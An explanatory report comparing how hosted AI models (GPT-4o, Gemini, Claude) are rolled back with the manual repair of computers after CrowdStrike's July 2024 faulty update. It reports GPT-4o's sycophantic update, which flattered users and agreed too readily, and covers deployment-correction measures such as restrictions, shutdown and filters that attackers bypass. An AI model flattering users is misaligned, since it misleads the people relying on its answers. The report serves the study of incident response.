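# Undoing a faulty release: hosted AI models compared with software and models on devices

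## What it takes to undo a faulty release

When a new version of a piece of software or an AI model turns out to be faulty, the company that makes it usually brings back the previous version. The work this takes varies enormously. In April 2025 OpenAI found that an update had made GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, flatter people and agree with them too readily. OpenAI restored an earlier version, and ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*) had nothing to install or repair. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate (TechTarget, *CrowdStrike*). CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes (CrowdStrike, *Remediation and Guidance Hub*, 2024), but many customers then had to repair their crashed computers themselves, often by hand. The difference was mostly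 due to where the faulty copies were running and who could reach them.

### Versions, copies and where they run

A version is one fixed state of a program, and a release makes a version available for other people to use. In an AI model, the part that usually changes between versions is the weights, the numbers that the model acquired in training and that largely determine its output for a given input. They are stored in a file, often a very large one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a chat interface. A fault can be in a model or in the other components, and the fix can be made in either.

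A hosted model runs on servers that its provider controls. Users send text to the servers through a web page or an app, and the servers send back an answer. The ChatGPT app works this way, so a phone with the app holds no copy of GPT-4o. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) classes such models as closed, because the processing between input and output is hidden, and contrasts them with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Undoing a release depends on who holds copies of the model, not on whether its processing is hidden. A company that hosts an open-weight model can replace its own copy at any time but cannot control the copies that other people have downloaded.

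An endpoint is a device at the user's end of the network. TechTarget's *endpoint device* lists laptops, phones, printers, shop tills and smart meters, and a car's computer also counts. Software on an endpoint normally changes through an update channel, the software and network path by which the device receives and installs new files. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes a typical one. A system in the company's cloud creates and sends out a "channel file", the CrowdStrike program on each computer saves it to disk, and a component of that program reads it. Every step after sending happens on the customer's machine, which must be running.

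### Rollback and its alternatives

Rollback means replacing a faulty version with an earlier one that worked. Rolling forward means correcting the fault and shipping the result as a newer version. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, explains why engineers at Google prefer to roll back before they investigate the fault. Developers are almost bound to make mistakes when they write a fix while users are seeing errors and an anxious manager is waiting, and Google had many times seen hurried fixes miss the fault or make matters worse. The patched version has also skipped the usual testing, whereas the old one has already worked in service.

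Rolling forward is better than rolling back when the old version can no longer run, or when it has a worse defect, such as a security hole that the update fixed. The two can look alike from outside. CrowdStrike, for example, restored its earlier content by sending a file with a later timestamp, which became the active one.

Sometimes a company can leave the new version running and switch off only the faulty part, using a built-in setting called a feature flag. *Implement change*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, recommends flags partly because a team can turn off a troublesome feature without rolling anything back. But the flag has to exist before the fault appears, and it helps only if the fault is confined to one feature. Excessive agreeableness in a language model probably isn't, since it can show up in an answer on any subject. The provider can instead restrict the model.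 *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for responding to incidents with advanced AI models, lists measures such as filtering a model's outputs, reducing the amount of text it can process at once and cutting off its access to other software.

Withdrawing a product leaves its users without a replacement. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled its model Galactica after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few other products depended on either at the time, and worry that companies will be less willing to pull a model that many products depend on.

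Article 3 of the EU's AI Act distinguishes "withdrawal" from "recall". Withdrawal covers measures to stop an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall covers getting a system back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. CrowdStrike's update was not an AI system under the Act, but the same distinction applies. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in 78 minutes, but dealing with the copies already distributed took days. Providers of hosted models can also restrict access without shutting down the whole service. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on AI models in use, treats slowing down access, suspending one customer, retiring one model version after notice and closing the whole platform as separate procedures.

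### Five conditions for an easy rollback

"Easy" here means that one decision by the maker puts every user back on a working version within about a day, and that nobody has to visit a device. Five things must hold for that. The list is this reference's own:

1. A good earlier version still exists and can run.
2. Someone has the authority to order the switch.
3. The order reaches every running copy.
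4. Each copy can carry out the order without a person present.
5. Whatever depends on the model or program still works with the older version.

To undo a faulty release, a team needs an earlier version to return to. Keeping one is simple, but it must also still run and be free of the fault. Hilton advises teams that have not rolled back for a few weeks to do so "just because", while the new release is healthy, so that they find incompatible versions and broken automation before they need to roll back. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists returning to "known-safe" checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) among the steps AI providers may have to take after a security incident. O'Brien and colleagues consider the case where nobody can tell whether the previous model is any better, and the provider has to pull several versions at once.

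People who have the technical means to undo a release may still lack the authority to do it. Suppose a restaurant chain's new price file charges diners double on a Saturday. The manager on duty can see the error, and last week's file is on the same server, but only head office may restore it, and head office is closed until Monday. The reliability engineer Jos Visser faced a similar situation when a new release of a website proved faulty while its developers were asleep nine time zones away. Visser halted the release and restored the last good version. His colleagues were furious, because nobody had rolled the site back in its ten years and their own changes in the same release now had to wait a week. At Google, by Hilton's account, nobody takes a rollback request as an attack on the team behind the release. O'Brien and colleagues want AI developers to settle who decides before an incident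 happens.

A company can quickly correct what it hosts itself, but copies of software can end up out of its reach, such as on a laptop in a drawer, on a machine whose owner deliberately keeps it offline, or with people who don't want to follow the maker's instructions. O'Brien and colleagues limit their plan to models that users reach through an interface controlled by the developer or another upstream company. They consider the plan's restrictions largely unenforceable for openly released models.

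A television set-top box that freezes during an overnight update can't download the old software, even if the broadcaster has it ready, until someone restarts it by unplugging it and plugging it back in. A broadcaster with ten thousand frozen boxes needs ten thousand customers to be home and willing to do this. The need for a person at each machine also delayed CrowdStrike's customers, because many of their computers crashed again before they could download the corrected file.

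The last condition is the least obvious of the five. Old word processors often cannot open documents saved by a newer edition, so a user who goes back to the old program can lose access to anything written since the upgrade. Sandeep Pokkunuri, an engineer at AWS, describes the same failure on servers. If a new version starts compressing the data it stores, the old version cannot read that data because it has no decompression step. Amazon's engineers have found that changes in how programs store or exchange data are the most common reason a release cannot be rolled back. Even a very small change can prevent a rollback. For example, if two servers exchange a signal every five seconds to confirm that both are working, and an update lengthens the interval to ten, a server on the old version will close the connection after five seconds of silence.

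Amazon's remedy is to split the change between two releases. Suppose a service needs to move its stored data from format A to format B. The first release enables every server to read both formats but continues to write A. A few days later, when the team looks unlikely to need an older version, the second release starts writing B. The team can safely undo the second release, because the previous version already reads B. It cannot safely undo both, because the version before them reads only A. Even a careful team may therefore be able to go back only one release, and only because it prepared for this in advance.

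Other kinds of components also depend on AI models. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) treats an agent, a program in which a model carries out tasks with some independence, as six parts: the model, its prompts, its stored memory, its tools, the logic that coordinates them and the rules that constrain it. If the operator restores only the model, the other five parts stay as they were under the newer model, possibly in a form that the older one handles badly.

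### Three clocks

A company can truthfully give three different figures for how long a recovery took: the time until it stopped distributing the faulty version, the time until the copies in use worked again, and the time until the people who rely on them were back at normal work. The last figure matters most to those people and is the hardest to measure.

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file long before all the affected computers were repaired and normal work resumed. The company released the file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and reverted it at 05:27, and computers that came online only after that were unharmed. Many of the others were working again within hours. According to CrowdStrike's hub, more than 97 per cent of its Windows installations were online nearly six days after the release, and about 99 per cent after nearly eleven. These percentages compare all Windows installations with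 the week before, including those that never crashed, so they do not measure the share of crashed computers that had been repaired. They also cannot show when repairs ended, because the count normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week. Normal work can take longer to return. A hospital may have days of paper notes to type in after its computers restart, and an airline may have crews and aircraft in the wrong cities.

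With a hosted model, withdrawing the faulty version and repairing the copies in use are nearly the same step, because those copies are on the provider's own servers. The full rollback of GPT-4o took around 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The consequences outside the servers can last longer, since people may have acted on the model's bad advice and an agent may have sent a message or paid a bill. Lonkar notes that a rollback restores a configuration but cannot undo irreversible actions in the outside world. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind, proposes that an organisation withdrawing such a system name an officer responsible for the remaining risk and the repair work.

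The two times are also measured from different starting points. CrowdStrike's 78 minutes are counted from the release, so they include the time its staff needed to notice the crashes. OpenAI's 24 hours are counted from the start of the rollback. OpenAI began rolling back about four days after it began the release, and most of that time passed before the company was sure that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Being able to replace every copy at once does not help a provider while it still believes the release is sound. Testing and monitoring shorten that delay, but this report covers only what happens once somebody knows that a release is faulty.

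## How a provider reverts a hosted model

A provider reverts a hosted model by sending every user's requests to servers that run the earlier version. The change to the routing instructions can be a single line. Most of the work is preparing the servers and moving the requests of hundreds of millions of people to them without causing a second failure.

### From a model's name to its weights

When someone types a question into a chatbot app, the app sends it to the provider along with the name of the model that should answer. A program called a router looks up the name in a table to find the version it currently stands for, then passes the request to servers that hold that version's weights in memory. The servers compute the answer and return it to the app. Large models run on accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic these models use, and a single copy of a model often needs several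 of them.

Suppose the table links the name "assistant" to version 8, and version 8 turns out to be faulty. An engineer changes the entry to version 7. The app still uses the name "assistant", but every new request now goes to servers that hold version 7.

The name can also lead to different models for different people. When OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ChatGPT in October 2026, subscribers to the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans got GPT-6 Sol, while people on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan got GPT-6 Luna, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Three weeks later OpenAI replaced Luna with a version that gives shorter and less flattering answers, and kept the name. The new version makes more factual errors than the old one on all six of OpenAI's measures, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), which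 cites OpenAI's safety document. OpenAI could presumably restore the 7 October version under the same name.

A change of model also applies to conversations already under way. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing chats continued on newer models, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). A rollback likewise moves existing chats to the older version. A chat model normally receives the earlier part of the conversation as input, so the restored version will still receive any bad answers the faulty one gave.

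An error in the table can cause an outage even when the models work. On 10 August 2026 a faulty change at GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, cut the list of models in its assistant Copilot to as few as one. For about an hour, requests for a missing model failed with a "model not found" error, while requests for the remaining models went through, according to GitHub's *Disruption with Copilot for access to some models* (2026).

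Correcting the table may not help everyone immediately, because many systems keep temporary copies, called caches, of such lists to avoid looking them up each time. In May 2026, GitHub (2026) rolled back another change, which had shortened Copilot's list of models. It finished the rollback at 15:34 UTC, within 24 minutes of the first errors, but users continued to have trouble for up to another hour, until the caches expired. The incident ended at 16:35.

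### What has to be ready

Changing the table helps only if servers are already running the older version or can start running it soon. The provider needs the old weights, which are cheap to store compared with running them. It also needs compatible serving software, the program that loads the weights and computes answers. If engineers rewrote that software for the new model, they may have to restore the old software too.

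Accelerators are harder to find at short notice. Both versions need them during a switch, and a provider with none to spare must take them from the version answering users. If it takes too many at once, the remaining servers can't keep up, and users get errors instead of poor answers. On 14 January 2026 Anthropic deployed a change that temporarily reduced its serving capacity, and users of two of its Claude models got errors. The company rolled back the change and restored full capacity, and service returned to normal in about four hours, according to Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5* (2026). Anthropic announced at 09:34 UTC that it was rolling out a fix, but by 10:16 it was working on a fix again, and it did not report one in place until 13:31.

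The system prompt has to match the model too. This is text that the provider adds before the user's first message and adjusts to suit each model's tendencies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, tends to write at length, so Anthropic added an instruction to its programming assistant, Claude Code, to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Later tests showed a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and the company removed the instruction after four days. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* adds that staff now have guidance to apply a change made for one model to that model only. A provider that restores an old model but keeps the new prompt can create the same kind of mismatch.

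Settings can go wrong in the same way. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced the time its GPT-5.2 Thinking model spent on a question at two levels users could choose, and unintentionally reduced it at a third. OpenAI restored the third level on 4 February, more than three weeks later, without reverting to an older model.

Finally, many services pass requests or answers through a safety filter, a separate program that looks for dangerous or forbidden content. Several models may share one filter, so either the older model has to work with the current filter or the provider has to restore an earlier one for all of them.

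### Moving the traffic

A provider seldom moves all its users in one step. The router can send 1 per cent of requests to one version and 99 per cent to another, and engineers can raise the share in stages while they watch for errors and slow answers. OpenAI uses a similar division before a launch, when it gives a candidate model to a small number of users and compares their reactions with other people's. (With the flattering GPT-4o, those users seemed to like it.)

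A release becomes much harder to undo as it spreads. If engineers find the fault while the new version is answering 5 per cent of requests, the servers still running the old version can probably take over those requests within minutes. Once the release is complete, the provider has usually loaded the new weights onto most of the machines that held the old ones, so it has to load the old weights again, one group of machines at a time.

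This example uses invented numbers to show how long reverting a model might take. Suppose a provider has 1,000 server groups and replaces the model on 50 at a time. Each batch takes 20 minutes to finish the answers in progress, load the old weights and check that the servers respond properly. All 20 batches therefore take 400 minutes, or 6 hours and 40 minutes.

While one batch is out of service, the other 950 groups have to carry about 5 per cent more work than usual. The provider could replace 200 groups at a time and finish in 100 minutes, but the remaining 800 would then have to carry 25 per cent more, which they may not be able to do in a busy hour. If engineers instead watched each batch for another 52 minutes before starting the next, the switch would take 24 hours.

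A provider with 1,000 idle groups of machines could load the old version onto all of them at once and then redirect the traffic. But it would be paying for twice the hardware it normally uses, which is hard to justify for a large model because accelerators are expensive.

### Dated snapshots

Businesses that build products on a hosted model usually send it requests from their own programs through an interface called an API. Providers often let them request a snapshot, a fixed version whose name typically includes a date. A customer that requests the March snapshot still gets that version after the provider points the model's general name to a new version in April. The customer can test the April version and switch when ready.

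Consumer apps and the API can change at different times. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left the API unchanged, and Anthropic's problems with Claude Code that spring did not affect its API. The two can also change together, as when OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API in May 2026.

Choosing a snapshot does not protect customers from faults in the software that runs the model. The software developer Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, notes that Anthropic has said it does not change a released model's weights without changing the version number, yet a faulty upgrade of its serving software in August 2025 made Opus 4.1 worse for 56.5 hours. Customers who had chosen a fixed version were affected too, because their requests went through the same software.

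The snapshot itself may be the faulty release. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a snapshot of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had found an increase in content flags. A customer whose program names a faulty snapshot must change the program unless the provider redirects that name.

### The GPT-4o rollback, day by day

OpenAI used most of these steps to reverse the flattering GPT-4o update. The company began the release on Thursday 24 April 2025 and completed it on Friday. Staff watched early use and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

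OpenAI changed the system prompt first to reduce much of the harm quickly. A system prompt is a short piece of text, so a provider can replace it without reloading weights or finding spare accelerators. If the new wording makes matters worse, the provider can replace it again just as fast.

But a prompt could not remove the cause, because training had put the tendency to flatter into the updated model's weights. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its early view was that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. An instruction not to flatter people can counteract the tendency in many answers, but probably not in all of them.

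OpenAI also could not easily remove a single faulty change. The update combined several changes, including some to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial in separate tests. OpenAI suspected that the changes had caused the problem in combination. Rolling forward would therefore have required more training and testing. Restoring the whole previous version was quicker, although it also undid whatever the update had improved.

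OpenAI said it took a day because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. It has not published how many servers it switched, how many it switched at a time or how much capacity it had in reserve, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 24 hours was unavoidable. The calculation above shows that a cautious switch in batches could plausibly take a day, and that a provider with more spare machines or a greater tolerance for risk could switch much faster.

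There is some evidence that OpenAI moved users back to the old version in groups. On Tuesday its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that free users had been moved and that paid subscribers would follow, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025). So for part of that day, paid subscribers were more likely than free users to have the faulty model.

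### A Gemini rollback timed to the minute

Google published a more precise timeline for a rollback on 27 February 2026, when businesses using its Gemini models through the company's cloud service began to get errors. The times in the final report from Google Cloud (2026) are Pacific time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:37 | Errors begin |
| 04:54 | Automated monitoring alerts engineers |
| 06:00 | Most errors stop for customers who had reserved capacity |
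| 06:20 | Most errors stop for customers who pay per use |
| 06:35 | Google confirms that service is fully restored |

A change to the configuration of a safety filter that all Gemini models share caused the incident. Certain requests set off a fault that disabled part of the filter's capacity, and the rest could not handle the load. Engineers restored the previous configuration and added capacity. The incident lasted 1 hour and 58 minutes.

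Switching to an older model would not have helped, because requests to Gemini 2.0, Gemini 2.5 and the preview versions of Gemini 3.0 all went through the same filter, and the errors affected all of them. The errors also spread to other Google products that rely on Gemini, including the AI agent that answers Google Cloud support queries, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI Gemini API customers experienced increased error rates* (2026). The engineers had to find out which component had changed before they could roll anything back.

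This was much faster than the GPT-4o rollback, but the two aren't directly comparable. Google was restoring a small configuration, while OpenAI was restoring weights across its whole service. Monitoring software can also count failed requests, so Google had an alert after 17 minutes, whereas OpenAI had to judge whether a model was too agreeable. Google's full recovery came 101 minutes after the alert. Google has not said when the rollback began, so it's unclear how much of that time was spent finding the cause and how much on the rollback itself.

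A company that offers someone else's model has even less control over recovery. On 13 January 2026, GitHub introduced a configuration error during a model update, and an average of 18 per cent of Copilot requests failed over 46 minutes. GitHub rolled the change back, but recovery took another 35 minutes because OpenAI, which supplied one of the models, was having trouble with it (GitHub, 2026).

### Measures short of a rollback

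A provider may want an alternative to reverting when the older version has the same fault, or when the fault affects only a few users or uses. *Deployment corrections*, a 2023 plan by O'Brien, Ee and Williams, sorts the alternatives into five kinds. This early framework draws largely on practice in computer security and illustrates the measures with invented cases, so it is better evidence of what a provider could do than of how well the measures work.

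| What the provider restricts | Examples |
|---|---|
| Users | Block certain people or groups, or admit only approved ones |
| Frequency | Cap the number of prompts, users or applications |
| Capabilities | Filter outputs, restart sessions after a set number of prompts, stop customers from fine-tuning the model |
| Uses | Ban high-stakes applications, offer narrower versions, cut off access to tools |
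| Everything (shutdown) | Withdraw the model, disconnect the power, delete the model, or bar its return until an independent review |

The table has no row for rollback. The closest measure O'Brien and colleagues describe is withdrawal from the market, which may have to include earlier versions. The rows are ordered roughly from least to most disruptive, but a provider can combine measures from several rows. For example, it might let outside auditors keep the full model while giving everyone else a version that cannot use other software.

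Capability limits are probably the most familiar method in practice. In July 2026, days after launch, Meta removed an option in its image generator, Muse Image, that let people make pictures from strangers' public Instagram accounts. It left the rest of the generator running (Arora, 2026, *Meta removes controversial AI image feature from Instagram days after launch*).

A router can also apply such a limit by choosing the model according to the subject of a request. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. This was a precaution at launch, but a provider could add the same rule after an incident without affecting other requests. Anthropic had also limited Fable 5's help with developing AI models without telling users. It apologised after researchers found out, and promised to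 show people when another model was answering, according to Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model*. Hidden limits raise a question of trust, and a customer who doesn't know about one may also spend days looking for a fault in its own program.

One invented case shows why a provider might choose a frequency limit. A company raises the number of prompts that customers can send each hour, which makes it practical to run agents unsupervised for long periods. Some people use these agents to destabilise a small country's government, and others use them to steal trade secrets. The model hasn't changed, so there is no earlier version to restore. The company brings back the old hourly limit but exempts customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services.

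In the other case, the company shuts its model down because attackers are finding ways around its filters faster than staff can repair them, and the model is giving out dangerous biological information. It considers keeping the service open for approved customers but decides against it because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

O'Brien and colleagues think a shutdown is more likely than a targeted restriction to break customers' applications and, in some industries, to cause deaths. They therefore want providers to agree on fallbacks with customers beforehand. In the hypothetical shutdown, customers whose work affects people's safety are the first to switch to a less capable system or to human staff. A hospital or power company can do that only if it has kept the older system working and still employs people who know how to do the job.

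## Why CrowdStrike's customers had to repair machines one by one

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike replaced the faulty file on its own servers 78 minutes after releasing it. But many computers that had already downloaded the file crashed every time they started, before they could fetch the replacement.

### Crashing before the fix arrives

The faulty file contained patterns of suspicious behaviour for CrowdStrike's security program to look for. One pattern needed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the 21st, it read memory beyond the end of the input list and Windows crashed.

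CrowdStrike's software runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can watch what every other program does. An error there can crash the whole computer, whereas most programs can fail without doing so. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the kernel part loads early in start-up so that it can catch malicious software that starts before ordinary programs do.

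The security program loaded early in startup, which made recovery harder. The faulty file was on the computer's disk, so restarting did not remove it. At each start, the program read the file and crashed Windows as soon as a certain kind of message passed between two programs. To recover by itself, the computer had to connect to the network and download the corrected file before Windows crashed.

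The file affected only Windows computers that ran version 7.11 or later of the program and were online during those 78 minutes. The release came just after midnight on the east coast of the United States, when many office PCs are off, but it was early Friday afternoon in Sydney. Hospitals and airlines keep many computers running all night.

Even cautious customers could not delay the file. CrowdStrike let them stay one or two versions behind the newest release of the program, but that setting did not apply to files of detection patterns. CrowdStrike gave customers control over those files only after the incident.

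### Restarting, then Safe Mode

CrowdStrike told customers to restart the computer first, preferably with a network cable plugged in, because a wired connection comes up much faster than Wi-Fi. Some computers needed several restarts. *Dell PC self-help process to fix the BSoD (Blue Screen of Death)*, a help page for staff at SCU, an Australian university, recommends at least four restarts before trying anything else.

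Restarting fixed most of the crashed devices at ECU Health, a group of nine hospitals in North Carolina. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) reports 8,647 crashes there, on about 60 per cent of the group's 14,500 devices. Staff had to repair 729 devices by hand. Dennis, Evans and their colleagues work for ECU and are describing their own response, but their figures are unusually detailed.

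When restarting failed, a technician had to start the computer without CrowdStrike's program and delete the file. Windows has a Safe Mode for this kind of problem, which loads only the basic software the computer needs. Microsoft's *CrowdStrike issue impacting Windows endpoints causing an 0x50 or 0x7E error message* gives the procedure in 12 steps, which come down to these:

1. Hold the power button for ten seconds to turn the computer off, then turn it on again.
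2. Open the recovery menu, choose Safe Mode and restart.
3. Open a command window and go to the folder that holds CrowdStrike's files.
4. Delete every file that matches C-00000291*.sys, where the asterisk stands for any characters.
5. Restart the computer normally.

After that, Windows could stay up and the security program could download the corrected file.

IT departments usually repair remote computers with management software, but that software runs inside Windows and can't help until Windows has started, so somebody had to be at the keyboard. CrowdStrike made a video to show people working from home how to repair their own laptops if their IT department asked them to.

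Asking employees to do this was risky because the real instruction, to delete a system file, was much like what scammers might ask for. On the first day, ECU had to warn its staff about impostors offering IT help, and by 22 July criminals were circulating a fake recovery manual that installed software for stealing information.

Customers also had to find the broken machines. CrowdStrike's *Dashboards to identify Windows hosts impacted by the content update defect* (2024) describes a screen that marked a computer "CHECK" if it had received the faulty file and probably needed repair. At ECU, staff called the manager of every hospital unit to ask which machines were down, and put sticky notes on the machines that someone had already reported.

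### The BitLocker key

Many of the computers also had BitLocker, a Windows feature that encrypts the drive so that a thief can't read it. Normally a security chip unlocks the drive at start-up. If the computer starts in an unusual way, such as in Safe Mode, BitLocker may ask for a recovery key, because a thief could be trying to get around the Windows password. The key is 48 characters long, and every device has its own.

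Organisations usually keep these keys in a central store. SCU keeps them in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's users and computers, and only its IT staff can see them. Elsewhere, employees could find the key by signing in to their work account on a phone, selecting the broken computer and copying the key from the screen. CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024), the alert the company updated throughout the first day, links to instructions for finding keys in eight products.

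According to the University of Adelaide's *University mobilises CrowdStrike solution* (2024), many administrators did not have access to the keys. The consultancy S-RM (2024) warned on the day of the crash that businesses in this position might have to rebuild large numbers of computers. Rebuilding a computer means wiping its drive and reinstalling Windows, which destroys any work saved only on that computer.

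The key store can fail too. Active Directory runs on Windows servers, which can crash along with the laptops if they also have CrowdStrike's program. Suppose a company keeps all its keys in Active Directory, including the key to the server that runs it. If that server crashes and requires its key, the company may be unable to repair it, because staff can't read the key until the server is working again. A printed copy in a safe or a backup that staff can open on another machine would solve the problem.

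On 20 July, CrowdStrike published a method for repairing computers without their recovery keys. Its *BitLocker recovery without recovery keys* (2024) calls the method experimental and warns that it will not work on every configuration. The technician waits for the recovery screen, skips two requests for the key and opens a command window. The drive is still locked, but Windows keeps its start-up settings outside the encrypted part, so the technician can set the computer to restart in Safe Mode. The chip should then unlock the drive as usual.

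The technician still needs that computer's administrator password to sign in and delete the file. Many organisations also keep those passwords in a central directory, so this method may not help if the directory is down.

### Tools that made each repair quicker

On 21 July Microsoft released a tool that ran the repair from a USB stick. According to CrowdStrike's *Using the Microsoft Recovery Tool for Automated Host Remediation* (2024), the technician starts the broken computer from the stick, which loads a small separate copy of Windows and deletes the faulty file. The technician no longer has to type commands, but still has to visit the computer and enter its BitLocker key.

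The next day CrowdStrike (2024) published instructions for making two recovery disks of its own. One deleted the file automatically but required the BitLocker key. The other worked without the key but started the computer in Safe Mode, where someone with an administrator's password had to delete the file by hand. Organisations whose computers were already set up to start over the local network could use the network instead of handing out USB sticks.

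The accountancy firm Grant Thornton Australia found a quicker way to enter the recovery keys. The crash had hit hundreds of its PCs and more than 100 servers, according to TechSpot. Rob Woltz, an engineer there, remembered that a PC treats a barcode scanner as a keyboard, even during start-up. He bought a scanner for AU$55, displayed the keys as barcodes on a screen and scanned them into the broken machines.

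The firm bought more scanners and asked remote staff to bring their PCs to the office on Monday. By lunchtime it had repaired all its PCs in Australia, taking three to five minutes on each, according to Cybersecurity Reads (2024). Servers took about 20 minutes each.

CrowdStrike also introduced what it calls automated techniques on 22 July. One was probably adding the faulty file to its online list of known harmful files, which it says it did on 23 July UTC. A crashing computer with a strong network connection could then recover without anyone touching it. CrowdStrike made this change automatically for most customers, but those on its two government services had to ask for it.

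This was the closest CrowdStrike came to repairing crashed computers centrally, but it worked only if a computer connected before crashing again. If a computer could not connect in time, someone had to go to it.

David Boies, a lawyer for Delta Air Lines, alleged that an automated fix CrowdStrike offered on 21 July had a second bug, which kept many machines from recovering without further work, according to CRN's *Delta Hits ‘Inadequate’ CrowdStrike Apology, Reveals $380M Hit To Revenue*. Boies made the claim while Delta was threatening to sue CrowdStrike, so it needs independent confirmation.

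### Virtual machines

Some customers could repair their servers remotely because the servers were virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. An administrator can detach a virtual machine's virtual disk and connect it to another virtual machine, much as a technician might move a hard drive between two PCs.

To repair a virtual machine, the administrator detached its disk, saved a backup copy and connected the disk to a working machine. The working machine did not start Windows from that disk, so the faulty file did no harm. The administrator deleted the file, returned the disk and started the original machine. If there was a copy of the disk from before the faulty release, the administrator could restore that instead, but would lose anything the machine had stored after the copy was made.

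An administrator could do all this remotely, and software could repeat it across many machines. Within a day of the faulty release, CrowdStrike's alert linked to an automated procedure for Google's cloud. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), published on 20 July, reports that CrowdStrike had helped develop a similar large-scale fix for Microsoft's Azure cloud.

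About 700 of ECU's servers, which delivered patient records and other applications to staff, were even easier to repair. They load a fresh copy of their software at every restart and discard any changes made since the last one, so ECU only had to restart them after CrowdStrike had corrected the file. ECU had to repair its other affected servers in Safe Mode, like the laptops.

These servers ran the same security program and received the same faulty file as the computers that people had to visit. They were easier to repair because a working system outside them could replace the file or the whole disk. The provider of a hosted model can do the same by loading old weights onto its servers.

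### How the hours add up

The time that manual repairs take is simple to estimate:

hours per technician = machines × minutes per machine ÷ technicians ÷ 60

Suppose a company has 10,000 broken computers and 50 technicians, and each repair takes 15 minutes. The repairs take 150,000 minutes in total, or 50 hours per technician, which is more than six eight-hour shifts. This excludes time spent travelling to machines and looking up keys.

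At four minutes per computer, about what Grant Thornton achieved on its PCs, the same technicians would need only a little over 13 hours each. But Grant Thornton saved its technicians' time partly by having employees bring in their own computers, which isn't possible with supermarket tills or airport displays.

Travel can easily take longer than the repairs. Suppose a retailer has 1,000 broken tills, two in each of 500 shops, and the shops are an hour's drive apart. If each repair takes 15 minutes, the repairs take 250 hours in total and the driving takes about 500.

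Restarting can reduce the number of machines that need manual repair. At 15 minutes each, ECU's 729 manual repairs would have taken about 182 hours. If all 8,647 crashes had needed manual repair, the total would have been about 2,160 hours. ECU recovered most of its devices within 24 hours, which would have been much harder without the restarts.

The formula assumes that technicians work on one machine at a time, although they can often start a second while the first is restarting. It also leaves out waiting and confusion, which slow repairs, and the time before repairs start. At ECU, the first reports of crashes came at 1:30 a.m. local time, three minutes after CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file. The executive on call heard about them at 3:40, and an email telling all staff to restart their computers twice went out at 8:20.

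### What 97 per cent measured

CrowdStrike calls each installed copy of its program a sensor. It reported that more than 97 per cent of Windows sensors were online on 24 July and about 99 per cent on 29 July. These figures include sensors on computers that never crashed. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, credited automated recovery and the company's support staff for the progress, according to SC Media.

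Calculating how many of the crashed computers had recovered would require the number that crashed and the total number of sensors, which CrowdStrike did not give with the percentages. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but did not explain how it arrived at the figure or say how many of those devices a restart had already fixed.

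Suppose, for illustration, that CrowdStrike had 25 million Windows sensors. With 97 per cent online, 750,000 were offline. If all of them were on computers that had crashed, about 9 per cent of the 8.5 million crashed computers were still down after nearly six days. With 99 per cent online, 250,000 were offline, or about 3 per cent of the crashed computers.

The normal weekly variation of about 1 per cent is another 250,000 sensors in this example, enough to hide a large number of computers still waiting for repair. Kurtz addressed customers "still affected" in a statement on 6 August, so some may have been waiting well after 29 July.

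It is also unclear how many machines people repaired by hand. ECU, a hospital group, did so after about one crash in twelve. The same proportion of the 8.5 million affected machines would be about 700,000, but one group is weak evidence for the whole world. Delta, for example, said it had to repair and restart every affected system manually.

### Getting back to normal work

Repairing the computers did not immediately get Delta's flights back on schedule. More than half of the airline's IT systems ran on Windows, and after staff repaired them, the applications needed more time to synchronise with one another. The system that makes sure every flight has a full crew in the right place took the longest. Delta had enough crew members, but matching them to flights again took a great deal of manual work.

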